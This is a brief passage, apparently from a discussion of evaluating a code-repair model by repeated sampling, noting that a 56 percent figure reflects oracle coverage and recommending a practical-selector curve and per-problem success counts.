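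The selector entry shows that the 56 percent figure is coverage. Estimating how the system would do on new bugs requires a second curve, made with a selector available in practice, such as tests the model writes itself.

A full report would also list how many attempts succeeded on each problem, since the number of bits of optimization a correct answer represents depends on that success rate and not on the budget.
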